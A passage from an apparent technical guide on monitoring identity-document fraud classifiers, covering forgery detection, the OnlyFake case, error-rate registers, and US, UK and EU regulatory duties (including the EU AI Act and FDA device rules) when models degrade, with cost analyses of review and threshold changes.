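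The result shows that this kind of search can find a large series of forgeries that a working service has missed. It is weaker evidence about subtle or AI-generated forgeries, because a printed copy is one of the oldest kinds of attack. The network had also learned to separate layouts, so the groups may have stood out partly because of their passport designs. Li and colleagues do not report where genuine passports of the same designs lie, which would show whether this was the case.

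They also describe using one confirmed forgery to find related ones that shared no device or account data with it, but they don't say how many they found.

The paper proposes judging the method by the number of forgeries found per unit of human review, but doesn't report the hours spent or how many suspicious groups turned out to be legitimate. The images farthest from their group's centre included many that were blurred or too dark to read, as well as photographs of screens, prints and deepfakes. The paper doesn't give the proportions, so a team cannot use it to estimate its review workload.

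How much fraud remained hidden is also unknown. Li and colleagues chose not to measure what share of all fraud the method finds, partly because labels in live traffic are incomplete. Their plot shows known forgeries scattered across several layouts, and a search for separate groups could miss similar ones. The comparison with existing detectors covers only forgeries in the three groups, so it doesn't show how much fraud those detectors caught that the new method would miss. The data are private, so nobody outside Persona can check the results.

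### New template or new forgery

Like forgeries from one source, images of a redesigned licence form a dense group away from the known templates. The cards resemble one another because they all come from the government printer. New camera software can also produce a group, so the team should first check whether the images share a phone model or app version.

If the example service treated Incident A's new template as a forgery, it could reject 200 honest customers a day. If it treated a series of forgeries as a new template and added them to the reference set, later forgeries would look normal.

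Official specimens are the best starting point for telling a new genuine template from a new kind of forgery. PRADO, a public register run by the Council of the European Union, has pictures and descriptions of genuine identity and travel documents from EU members and many other countries. Issuing authorities also often announce redesigns in advance.

| Check | New template | New series of forgeries | Weakness |
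|---|---|---|---|
| PRADO or an issuer's notice | Shows the same design | Shows no such design, or one that differs in detail | An entry may appear after the first cards |
| Chip | Valid signature | No valid signature | Many licences have no chip |
| Issuer's records | Number and details match | Often no match | A forgery with a real person's details can match |
| Customers | Many unrelated people | Often linked accounts | Forgeries from one source may have no visible links |

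A few valid chip readings are strong evidence that a design is real, but they don't show that every card in the group is genuine, because forgers can copy the new design too. Das and colleagues add that even a genuine chip is vulnerable to relay attacks, in which a fraudster passes on signals from a chip held elsewhere. They also note that many remote checks cannot read chips.

If the register has no entry and the issuer has not replied, the group remains unresolved. Reviewers can decide individual cases in the meantime, but nobody should add the images to the reference set.

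### Official warnings and the OnlyFake case

A team can learn from outside warnings what to search for before a series of forgeries reaches it. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, said that banks had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated images of driving licences and passports and used them to open accounts for receiving and laundering stolen money.

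Banks often found generated documents when they re-examined the papers from an account's opening, so the forgeries had passed the first check. FinCEN's warning signs include documents that contradict each other, coordinated activity among similar accounts, and customers who report repeated technical faults during a live check. FinCEN stresses that no single sign proves fraud, and it does not give a count of generated documents.

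OnlyFake is the best-documented case of a single source supplying many forgeries. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (2026), in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, describes sales from about 2021 to 2024 of images that imitated driving licences from all 50 US states and passports from the US and about 56 other countries. Customers could buy packages of up to 1,000 images.

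Das and colleagues call all of these documents AI-generated, which probably goes too far. Prosecutors did not mention AI when they announced the plea. Nazarenko told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that he began with manual editing, then built reusable templates and a website that filled them in, and added generative AI later. A detector that looks only for traces of AI image generators could therefore miss some of these documents. The case did not end the method, since OnlyFake inspired copycats and the FBI shut down only some of its competitors.

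A source that imitates so many documents is a problem for a search based on layout, because its forgeries may fall into dozens of groups of a few images each. A second search, on the uncropped photographs, might link these groups.

Newer alerts describe other uses of false documents. In July 2026, FinCEN (2026) warned that rings stealing US student aid may use AI to generate documents that combine stolen personal data with invented details. A June 2026 advisory from FinCEN and three banking regulators covers false licences, social security cards and residence cards used to obtain work (Mondaq, *FinCEN, FDIC, OCC, And NCUA Issue Joint Advisory On Unlawful Employment*).

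### Official figures and vendors' statistics

Companies that sell identity checks benefit from alarming figures. Das and colleagues list industry surveys, loss estimates and official alerts together, and acknowledge that the evidence behind them varies. A team should separate the figures by who produced them and what they count.

| Figure | Producer | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 documents | US prosecutors | Images generated through OnlyFake |
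| $1 billion in 2025 | US Department of Education | All student-aid fraud that it says it prevented |
| 69% of organisations | Forrester and Experian | Those in an Indian survey that considered their identity checks inadequate against AI-generated documents |
| 222 documents | Persona | Forgeries in one collection that its own detectors had missed |

None of these figures gives the share of submitted documents that are forged. The prosecutors' figure comes from a criminal case with a guilty plea, so it is good evidence that the method exists and can supply many customers. The survey measures opinion, and Experian sells identity checks. The official $1 billion figure also needs care, because it covers every kind of student-aid fraud and comes from the agency that claims to have prevented it.

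The service's own confirmed cases are more useful than any of these for setting priorities. An outside warning is enough reason to search for a forgery method, but not to assume that the method accounts for a particular share of the traffic.

### From a warning to a named typology

Government alerts usually describe a whole scheme, such as student-aid fraud, while a classifier sees only an image. Someone on the fraud team therefore has to translate each warning into a fraud typology that the service can test. The team can keep these in a register, where each entry records:

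- a name and a short description of what reaches the system, including whether it arrives through the camera
- the documents affected
- the source and date of the warning
- whether investigators have confirmed a case in the service's own traffic
- the test images, and the typology's own APCER with the number of images behind it.

The test images can come from confirmed cases, from other institutions, or from the forgeries that staff make for testing. The rules for the fixed test set also apply to these images.

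An APCER calculated from confirmed live cases is accurate only if the search covered both accepted and rejected images. In Incident B, searching only accepted images would miss the rejected forgeries and give an APCER of 100% for the new method instead of 80%.

Giving a new typology its own entry in the register can change the service's reported performance even though the model has not changed. Incident B's APCER is 12.5% when pooled over all attacks. Under the convention of reporting the worst attack type, it becomes at least 80% once the new method has its own entry. The register should therefore show when the team added each entry, so that an auditor can tell whether a rise in APCER comes from a new entry or a new failure.

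Entries with very few test images can distort that figure. If the model has accepted two of three known forgeries of one type, the observed APCER is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%. The team should mark such a result as provisional and collect more test images before comparing it with the others.

The finished register lists the kinds of forgery most likely to get past the service, so only people who need it should have access. The version for managers or outside auditors can leave out the test images and any description detailed enough to copy.

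## What the rules require when a model degrades

Whether the team must report a rise in BPCER or APCER, correct it or stop using the model depends on what the classifier is for, who operates it and where. The rise does not in itself break a law. The relevant texts include both binding law and regulators' guidance, which describes good practice but is not compulsory.

| Rules | Who they apply to | Legal force | Does a retrained model need outside approval? |
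|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification and anti-money-laundering law | Banks and many other financial firms | Binding | No |
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Mainly US banks with assets over $30 billion | Guidance | No |
| UK supervisory statement SS1/23 | UK banks with approved internal capital models | Supervisory expectations | Not for a document check |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of certain systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Sometimes, after a substantial modification |
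| US medical device law | Manufacturers, and hospitals for some reports | Binding | Often, unless an authorised plan covers the change |

### US guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, the supervisor of national banks) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they also dropped a 2021 statement on models that support anti-money-laundering compliance.

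The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition includes a convolutional classifier but not a fixed rule that rejects expired licences. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a check that prompts GPT-5 to judge a photograph, as Das and colleagues did in their test.

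The regulators distinguish ongoing monitoring from outcomes analysis. Monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's outputs with what happened. For a document check, this comparison requires confirmed labels. A team can use drift tests and estimated error rates for monitoring, but not as a substitute for outcomes analysis.

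Action is appropriate when errors are material or when performance stays outside thresholds the bank has set. The bank may then need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The regulators give no numbers, so a bank can choose thresholds that miss a serious problem. For example, a BPCER limit of 4% would catch Incident A if applied to each template, but not if applied to all traffic together.

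SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no fixed interval and instead bases the frequency of monitoring on the kind of model, the available data and the model's importance. For fraud, even a monthly review would be slow, since Incident B lets in 450 extra forgeries in 30 days.

How much scrutiny a model deserves depends partly on its purpose. The regulators generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet legal requirements. A document check that a bank relies on to identify its customers is such a model, even if it costs little and doesn't directly affect any loan.

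The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. An examiner who finds no outcomes analysis therefore has no breach to cite. In a footnote, however, the regulators keep their power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. If the missing analysis let a known type of forgery through for months, for example, the examiner could cite the identification rules.

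No regulator has to approve a retrained document classifier. The bank normally validates a model before first using it, but may use it before validation if the business need is urgent. In that case the regulators recommend telling the relevant people about the model's limitations and considering controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. A bank facing Incident A could release a retrained model before validating it, for the new licence only, and have people review its decisions.

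### Models bought from a vendor

Many banks buy their document checks, and vendors often keep the code, training data and methods secret. The guidance still applies to these models, so banks should understand the design and development data and monitor the results themselves. That is difficult if the vendor returns only "pass" or "fail". To calculate the error rates for one licence, the bank also needs details that the vendor would have to log and share, such as the template and the score.

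A vendor can also change the model without the bank noticing. For generative and agentic systems, National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends contract terms on material changes, incident reports and audit rights. A retrained convolutional classifier can cause the same problem. State examiners, who also supervise nonbank financial companies, may ask for vendor inventories and records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*.

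Federal guidance on vendor relationships may soon become looser. In September 2026, the three regulators and the National Credit Union Administration proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third parties. They complained that banks had turned its detailed examples into checklists, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal would let a bank match its oversight to the risk of each relationship. As with the April guidance, failure to follow the new guidance would not itself lead to supervisory action, as The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports. Comments closed on 16 November 2026, and the 2023 guidance remains in place until the regulators adopt a final version.

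### The OCC's framework for newer AI

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, but the framework is mainly for systems that generate content or take actions. A footnote leaves non-generative and non-agentic models under the April guidance.

Under this distinction, different documents could apply to two models in the same identity check. Suppose a convolutional network scores each photograph and a generative model writes a verdict on the doubtful ones. The April guidance covers the network, while an examiner might use the November framework for the generative model. Neither document creates binding requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to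 assess themselves against the framework.

The regulators also promised to issue a request for information on model risk, including banks' use of AI. In April, the OCC (2026) expected to see it "in the near future". It was still planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Steptoe does not mention it in its 16 November account of the steps since April, so it had probably not appeared by then. The FDIC has published a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

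### The UK's supervisory statement

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks for financial soundness, published its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, and they took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate regulatory capital with their own models. The expectations cover these firms' other models too, including those that detect fraud.

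The PRA expects a firm to keep an inventory of its models, rank them by importance, validate them independently and monitor their performance against set thresholds. The firm should have a process for adjusting a poorly performing model's outputs, restricting its use or escalating the problem. A senior manager is responsible for the whole framework. The PRA also expects firms to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that do not count as models, whereas the US definition of a model excludes such rules.

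For a document check, the bank should therefore decide in advance what levels of BPCER and APCER would lead to a restriction, and who can order it. The bank does not need the PRA's permission to retrain the classifier. The rules that require permission for some changes to capital models do not apply to document checks.

A supervisory statement is not a rule, so a firm does not break the law simply by departing from it. But the PRA can use the statement when judging whether a firm meets binding rules on governance and risk control. SS1/23 therefore carries more weight in an examination than the April guidance does in the US.

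### The duty to know the customer

A bank is still legally required to identify its customers when its classifier fails. In the US, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires the bank to collect at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and then verify the customer's identity using procedures suited to the risk.

By law, those procedures must let the bank form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The FDIC explains that the bank need not confirm that every detail is accurate. FinCEN and the banking regulators stress in their joint interpretation of the rule that the procedures must take account of how customers open accounts. A bank that lets customers open accounts by phone camera therefore has to consider forgeries designed for that method.

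No particular APCER makes a bank's belief unreasonable. The example service accepts ten attacks a day even in ordinary traffic. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, cautions that minor weaknesses alone do not indicate an inadequate programme. But once a bank knows that its classifier accepts 80% of forgeries of one kind of licence, it would struggle to defend accepting that kind of licence on the classifier's score alone.

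The rule allows a bank to verify a customer's identity without a document image, for example by comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau or public database. This could let honest customers keep opening accounts during Incident A. However, the FDIC notes that a bank's written procedures must specify when it will use documents, other methods or both, so the bank should add the fallback to them before it needs it.

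The procedures must also specify what the bank will do when it cannot verify a customer's identity, including when it will refuse an account, what transactions it will allow while it keeps trying, when it will close an account, and when it will file a suspicious activity report. A bank generally has 30 days to file such a report after detecting facts that call for one, or 60 days if it has no suspect. A bank must report most suspected crimes only if they involve at least $5,000, so a forged licence on an unused account may not require a report, although the bank can file one voluntarily.

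After a bank identifies a customer, the eCFR text on anti-money-laundering programmes also requires it to keep monitoring for suspicious transactions and to update customer information according to risk. If the bank discovers a series of forgeries after opening the accounts, it cannot treat the classifier's original pass as final. The board must approve the programme, but the rule does not require a vote on each new version of a classifier.

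These American rules may change. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed to rewrite the requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes and to distinguish faults in a programme's design from faults in how a bank carries it out (Mondaq, *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*). A bank would have a design fault if it had no fallback for a failed document check, and an implementation fault if it had a sound fallback that nobody used. A further proposal in November concerns only the owners of companies that open accounts, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), so it would not change the check on an individual's licence.

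### Remote identity checks in Europe

EU banks must verify customers under national laws based on the anti-money-laundering directive. From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation will apply directly. Under both, a firm that cannot complete the required checks must not begin the business relationship and must consider reporting its suspicions.

The European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote customer onboarding, in effect since October 2023, come closest to a rule for document-checking tools that degrade. They are guidance, but national authorities and firms must make every effort to comply. Under the guidelines, a firm should assess a remote identification tool before using it, monitor it regularly, and carry out extra reviews when fraud attempts seem to be rising or when it finds a fault in how the tool works.

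When a firm finds an error that affected its checks, it should repair the tool and review the customers who passed through it. Depending on the risk, the firm may have to check them again, limit their transactions, end the relationship or report them. If Incident B ran for 30 days before anyone confirmed it, about 17,500 accepted licences could be affected, including roughly 480 forgeries. The similarity search described earlier could reduce the review to a few hundred images, but on the figures used there it would miss about a fifth of the forgeries. The firm would therefore also need to examine at least a random sample of the remaining licences.

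The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 similarly require a bank to verify identity from a reliable source independent of the customer. An electronic process counts only if it is secure from fraud and misuse and gives appropriate assurance that the person is who they claim to be. If a bank cannot complete its checks, it must not open the account. A bank that outsources the document check to a vendor remains responsible for it.

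The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes separate identity-proofing guidelines for US government services. The 2025 revision, SP 800-63-4, includes requirements for checking documents remotely. The guidelines apply to federal agencies and reach private companies mainly through contracts and certification. A vendor that serves both banks and agencies may therefore have to meet two standards with one classifier.

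Anti-money-laundering rules mainly address accepted forgeries, so they give less protection to the 60 customers wrongly rejected each day in Incident A. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. An automatic refusal to open an account may fall under this rule. A service that sends every rejected image to a competent reviewer is in a much better position than one that refuses customers outright, provided the reviewer knows about the redesign.

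### Whether a document check is high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act places its strictest operating duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These are either products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, or systems for uses listed in Annex III. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

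No entry in Annex III names document checks, and several entries that come close contain exceptions:

- The biometrics entry covers remote identification but excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.
- The credit entry covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud.
- The border-control entry covers the identification of people but excludes the verification of travel documents.

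The biometric entry probably doesn't apply to the classifier, which judges whether a card is genuine. The exception matters for the separate step that compares the selfie with the portrait. Searching for the selfie in a list of known fraudsters goes beyond confirming a claimed identity, but it may still not count as remote identification, because the Act's definition concerns people who are not actively involved.

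The fraud exception removes fraud detection only from the entry on creditworthiness, so a fraud detector can still fall under another entry. The exception also might not cover a combined system that uses the document score to help decide whether someone deserves a loan. A bank should therefore keep the check's purpose separate from credit scoring and state that separation in its documentation.

It is harder to say whether a document check at a public benefits office is high-risk. Annex III includes systems that authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance. The check only establishes identity, but a wrong rejection could stop someone receiving money. The provider could argue that the classifier performs a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, which is one of the grounds on which the Act exempts a listed system from high-risk status.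 The provider would have to document that assessment, and the argument fails if the system profiles people.

An ordinary bank's stand-alone document check is therefore probably not high-risk, in which case Articles 20, 26, 72 and 73 would not apply to it, although a customer may demand similar terms by contract. The articles matter for credit-scoring systems, some public services and medical imaging.

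### Monitoring and stopping a high-risk system

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it at work. A bank that builds a high-risk model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Under Article 72, the provider must run a monitoring system proportionate to the risk. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including appropriate accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider must also state an accuracy level in the instructions for use, and deployers can compare this figure with live results.

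An overall figure could hide a failure like Incident A, so separate figures for each template would be more useful. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as a capture program that decides which images reach the classifier.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Before the Omnibus, the European Commission was due to set a template for it through a binding implementing act. The amended text, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, instead requires the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. That deadline is only three months before the duties of providers of listed systems begin, so a team that waits for the template will struggle to collect a baseline in time. For systems in the Annex III section that includes credit scoring, financial institutions may build the necessary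 elements into monitoring systems they already run under financial services law, if the protection is equivalent.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions. Banks satisfy this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

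A fall in accuracy triggers suspension only if it creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a benefits office uses a high-risk eligibility system that starts rejecting residence permits from one country after a redesign. The errors could deny support to people of particular nationalities, so the office would have a strong reason to suspend that use. One more missed forgery that costs a bank money is a less obvious risk of this kind.

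Under Article 20, the provider must act earlier, as soon as it has reason to think its system no longer complies with the Act. It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform those who distribute and use it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

"Withdrawal" here means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching new users. Taking it out of service where customers already use it is a "recall". A provider that only stops selling a faulty chest X-ray classifier has withdrawn it in the legal sense, but hospitals may still be running it.

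Providers that fail to take the required corrective action, and deployers that ignore their duties, can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lower limits apply to small companies.

### Serious incidents

Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. They must do so as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadlines are counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

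| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the authorities.

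When labels arrive late, it is hard to decide when an error has become an incident. One wrongly rejected permit may be an isolated mistake, but sixty rejections a day after a redesign, all from one country, could be evidence of unlawful discrimination. The team needs to record when it first had that evidence, because waiting for a precise error rate could use up the reporting period.

Retraining too quickly can also be a problem, because a provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities. The provider should preserve the old weights, threshold, software and relevant images before changing anything, and it can suspend the system while keeping them.

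For many medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental-rights law, because EU device law already requires reports of deaths and serious harm to health. Hospitals and manufacturers therefore cannot rely on the AI Act alone when they write incident procedures.

### When a change becomes a substantial modification

A provider assesses whether a high-risk system meets the Act before putting it into use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

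Retraining therefore doesn't automatically require a new assessment. Suppose a provider's original assessment includes a plan to add new versions of existing licences, and the plan fixes the architecture, the image sources and each template's error limits. The plan should cover a retrained model that adds Incident A's licence and stays within those limits. It would not cover using the same model to decide who deserves a loan, because that would change the model's purpose.

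It is less clear how the Act treats an unplanned change. A provider that replaces the training data to restore lost accuracy changes a property that the Act regulates, though possibly for the better. The recitals, which help interpret the Act, refer to changes that "may affect" compliance, so a cautious provider would not assume that an improvement is exempt. For systems that continue learning in use, the Act specifically exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation.

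For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the new assessment itself. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an independent organisation, and medical devices usually go through the assessment required by device law.

A deployer can also become the legal provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased X-ray classifier on its own scans might take over the duties to document, assess and monitor it. Older systems have a transitional exemption, but they can lose it if their design changes significantly after the new duties begin. Before retraining such a system, a team should check whether doing so would end the exemption.

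### Medical devices in the United States

Most imaging classifiers reach the US market after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears them as substantially equivalent to an existing device. The manufacturer then has to handle complaints and correct quality problems. No general rule requires manufacturers to continuously measure an AI device's accuracy in use, although the FDA can require monitoring for particular products.

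In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect a decline and when to respond. Comments were due on 1 December 2025. The agency presented the request as a basis for discussion, not as draft guidance, so the request itself created no new duty.

Binding reporting rules apply when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. The manufacturer generally has 30 calendar days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally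 report this within 10 working days of starting the correction or removal.

Failing to meet the performance claims on the label counts as a malfunction. A classifier with a stated sensitivity of 94% is expected to miss about 6 in every 100 collapsed lungs, so one miss does not show that it has malfunctioned. If it misses 15 of 100 after a scanner update, chance is unlikely to be the reason. The manufacturer then has to consider whether the malfunction could cause serious harm if it happened again, even if doctors caught every error this time.

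Retraining may also require permission. A medical device manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Since 2022, US law has also allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the authorised plan.

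The FDA's guidance divides such a plan into three parts. A description lists the permitted modifications. A protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

A hypothetical X-ray classifier detects collapsed lungs and is cleared for scanners from two makers. Its plan allows retraining for a third maker's scanner. The protocol requires testing on images from three hospitals that did not supply training data. The lower 95% confidence limit for sensitivity on the new scanner must be above 85%, and sensitivity on the old scanners may not fall by more than two percentage points.

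The retrained model detects 186 of 200 collapsed lungs on the new scanner, or 93%, with a lower confidence limit of about 89%. On the old scanners, its sensitivity falls from 94% to 93%. If it also meets the plan's other conditions, the manufacturer can update the instructions and release the model without a new clearance. A fall to 90% on the old scanners would violate the protocol, even if the model did well on the new one.

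The plan works only for changes that someone foresaw. A manufacturer that wanted the same classifier to detect pneumonia would need a new submission, because the plan covers another scanner, not another disease. A plan from 2019 that allowed only new scanners would not have let a manufacturer add COVID-19 to its classifier's findings in March 2020.

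## Choosing between restriction, retraining and withdrawal

The rules may require a team to act on a failing classifier, but they mostly let the team choose the remedy. It can keep monitoring, repair the software around the model, move the threshold, restrict the model, retrain it, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. Routing one type of licence to human reviewers can take minutes, while retraining and testing usually take weeks, so many incidents need both a quick response and a lasting fix.

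### Questions after an alarm

The team should start with the cheap checks, because they can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

| Question | Answer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the data or software broken? | Yes | Return to the earlier version, then repair the pipeline |
| | No | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Which segment changed? | One or more | Ask the remaining questions for those segments only |
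| 3. Has error risen above tolerance? | No | Watch |
| | Unknown | Collect labels, and restrict meanwhile if waiting could do serious damage |
| | Yes | Go to question 4 |
| 4. Can the service separate the affected images? | Yes | Restrict the model by taking those images away from it |
| | No | Withdraw the model, unless a new threshold brings both error rates within tolerance |
| 5. Is there an adequate fallback? | Yes | Send the restricted images there |
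| | No | Stop accepting those documents, or withdraw the model if they make up most of the traffic |
| 6. How long will a repair take? | Hours or days | Keep the restriction until the repair is ready |
| | Weeks | Keep the restriction, and retrain if the expected saving exceeds the cost |

For the first question, the engineer reruns the fixed test set and looks for faults in the data, such as missing values or a template code that the app now reports differently. If a new release has changed the test results, the service can return to the earlier version at once and repair the new one later. It has to restore the weights, threshold, cropping and resizing software together, because a model trained on images resized by one routine may misclassify images resized by another. Rolling back only fixes changes the service made itself. In Incident A, the previous model was not trained on the redesigned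 licence either, and the service cannot undo an update on its customers' phones.

Segments overlap, so one cause can set off several alarms. If rejections rise for both the licence and the newest app version, the engineer can check the same licence on older app versions and other documents on the new one. If rejections have risen only for the licence, whatever the app version, the app is probably not the cause. Knowing which images are affected also helps the engineer decide how large the response should be. Incident A affects 200 images a day, and withdrawing the model would also remove its decisions on 19,800 others that it handles as well as before.

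Continued monitoring is appropriate when a shift has caused no measured harm, such as when a new phone changes the embeddings but not the decisions. The team should still set a date to review the shift and decide in advance what result would lead to action.

A fallback is adequate if it catches the errors in question and can handle the extra work. A chip reading or an issuer check is a better fallback than reviewers against a forgery that leaves no visible trace. In Incident A, reviewers are a good fallback once someone has shown them the new design.

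### Moving the threshold

A team can move a threshold in minutes, without new training data. This works when a shift has moved the scores of genuine and false images by about the same amount. If a phone update lowers every score by 0.1, lowering the threshold for that phone by 0.1 restores both error rates.

In the example service's incidents, changing the threshold would mostly trade missed fraud against rejected customers. The simplified classifier described earlier gave a score of 0.73 to both a genuine card with the new template and a forgery with the printer's bands, so lowering its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would accept both. If the 16 forgeries accepted in Incident B score like ordinary genuine licences, a threshold high enough to reject half of the forgeries would also reject about half of the genuine licences, or about 280 honest customers a day.

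Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on past images from a Scottish breast screening service. The University of Aberdeen's *Grampian team pioneers breast screening Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mia was too sensitive at first, and that its performance changed when the mammography machines' software was updated. After one update, the share of women Mia would have called back for further tests roughly tripled, while the share called back by the first human reader barely changed. The increase appeared on four machines that received the update at different times, so the update was fairly clearly the cause.

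The researchers then used a separate threshold for each software version. On the test images, Mia would have called back 13% of women instead of the 48% at the vendor's original threshold, or about 16,000 fewer callbacks. It would have detected 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening, 21 fewer than at the original threshold.

Thresholds may also need to be reset during live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial at two screening services. After about two weeks, the program's callback rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, above the target, so the team reset the thresholds using the new data. In the next period the rates were 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first human reader at both services. The mix of women screened varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

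Even well-chosen thresholds may not make a classifier good enough to use on its own. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting separate thresholds for three devices cut the number of mammograms an AI program flagged by nearly a third. On its own, the program still performed worse than the existing system, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a conference settles doubtful cases.

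### The cost of reviewing accepted images

Suppose the bank behind the example service loses 2,000 euros on each accepted forgery, a review costs 3 euros, and reviewers catch 90% of the forgeries they see. These figures are invented. In Incident B, the service accepts roughly 580 images of the licence a day, including the 16 new forgeries. Reviewing all of them costs about 1,740 euros a day and prevents losses of 16 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 28,800 euros.

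If the same forgeries were spread across all templates, the service would have to review every accepted image to find them. The table compares the two cases, and its last row changes only the assumed loss per forgery.

| Per day | Licence only | All templates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted images reviewed | 580 | 19,429 |
| Forgeries among them | 16 | 25 |
| Cost of review | €1,740 | €58,300 |
| Loss prevented at €2,000 per forgery | €28,800 | €45,000 |
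| Loss prevented at €3,000 per forgery | €43,200 | €67,500 |

Reviewing everything saves money only if the loss per forgery is more than about 2,600 euros, so changing the estimate from 2,000 to 3,000 euros reverses the decision. The decision to review the licence is much less sensitive to the assumptions, because even reviewers who caught only 10% of the forgeries would prevent 3,200 euros of loss a day.

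In general, review pays for itself when the share of forgeries among the reviewed images is above

cost of a review / (share caught × loss per forgery)

Here that is 3 / (0.9 × 2,000), or one image in 600. In Incident B, about one accepted licence in 36 is a new forgery, but across all traffic only about one accepted image in 780 is a forgery of any kind. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on whether the service can separate the affected images. A similarity search that gathered most of the scattered forgeries into a small group would make review worthwhile again.

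Both money and the number of available reviewers limit the choice. If one reviewer can check about 110 images a day, checking the licence images takes five extra reviewers and checking all traffic takes about 177.

The team can use the same figures when it does not yet know whether error has risen. A day of unnecessary licence reviews costs 1,740 euros, while a day of necessary ones saves 28,800. Restricting the licence at once is worthwhile if the chance that the incident is real exceeds 1,740/28,800, or about 6%. The team can lift the restriction as soon as an audit shows the alarm was false.

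### Legal duties and harm to customers

This calculation includes only the bank's own costs. If the forgeries were spread over all templates, accepting them at a cost of 2,000 euros each would be the cheapest option, but the bank would still have to identify its customers. The bank would then have to find cheaper evidence than a review or stop opening accounts on the photograph alone.

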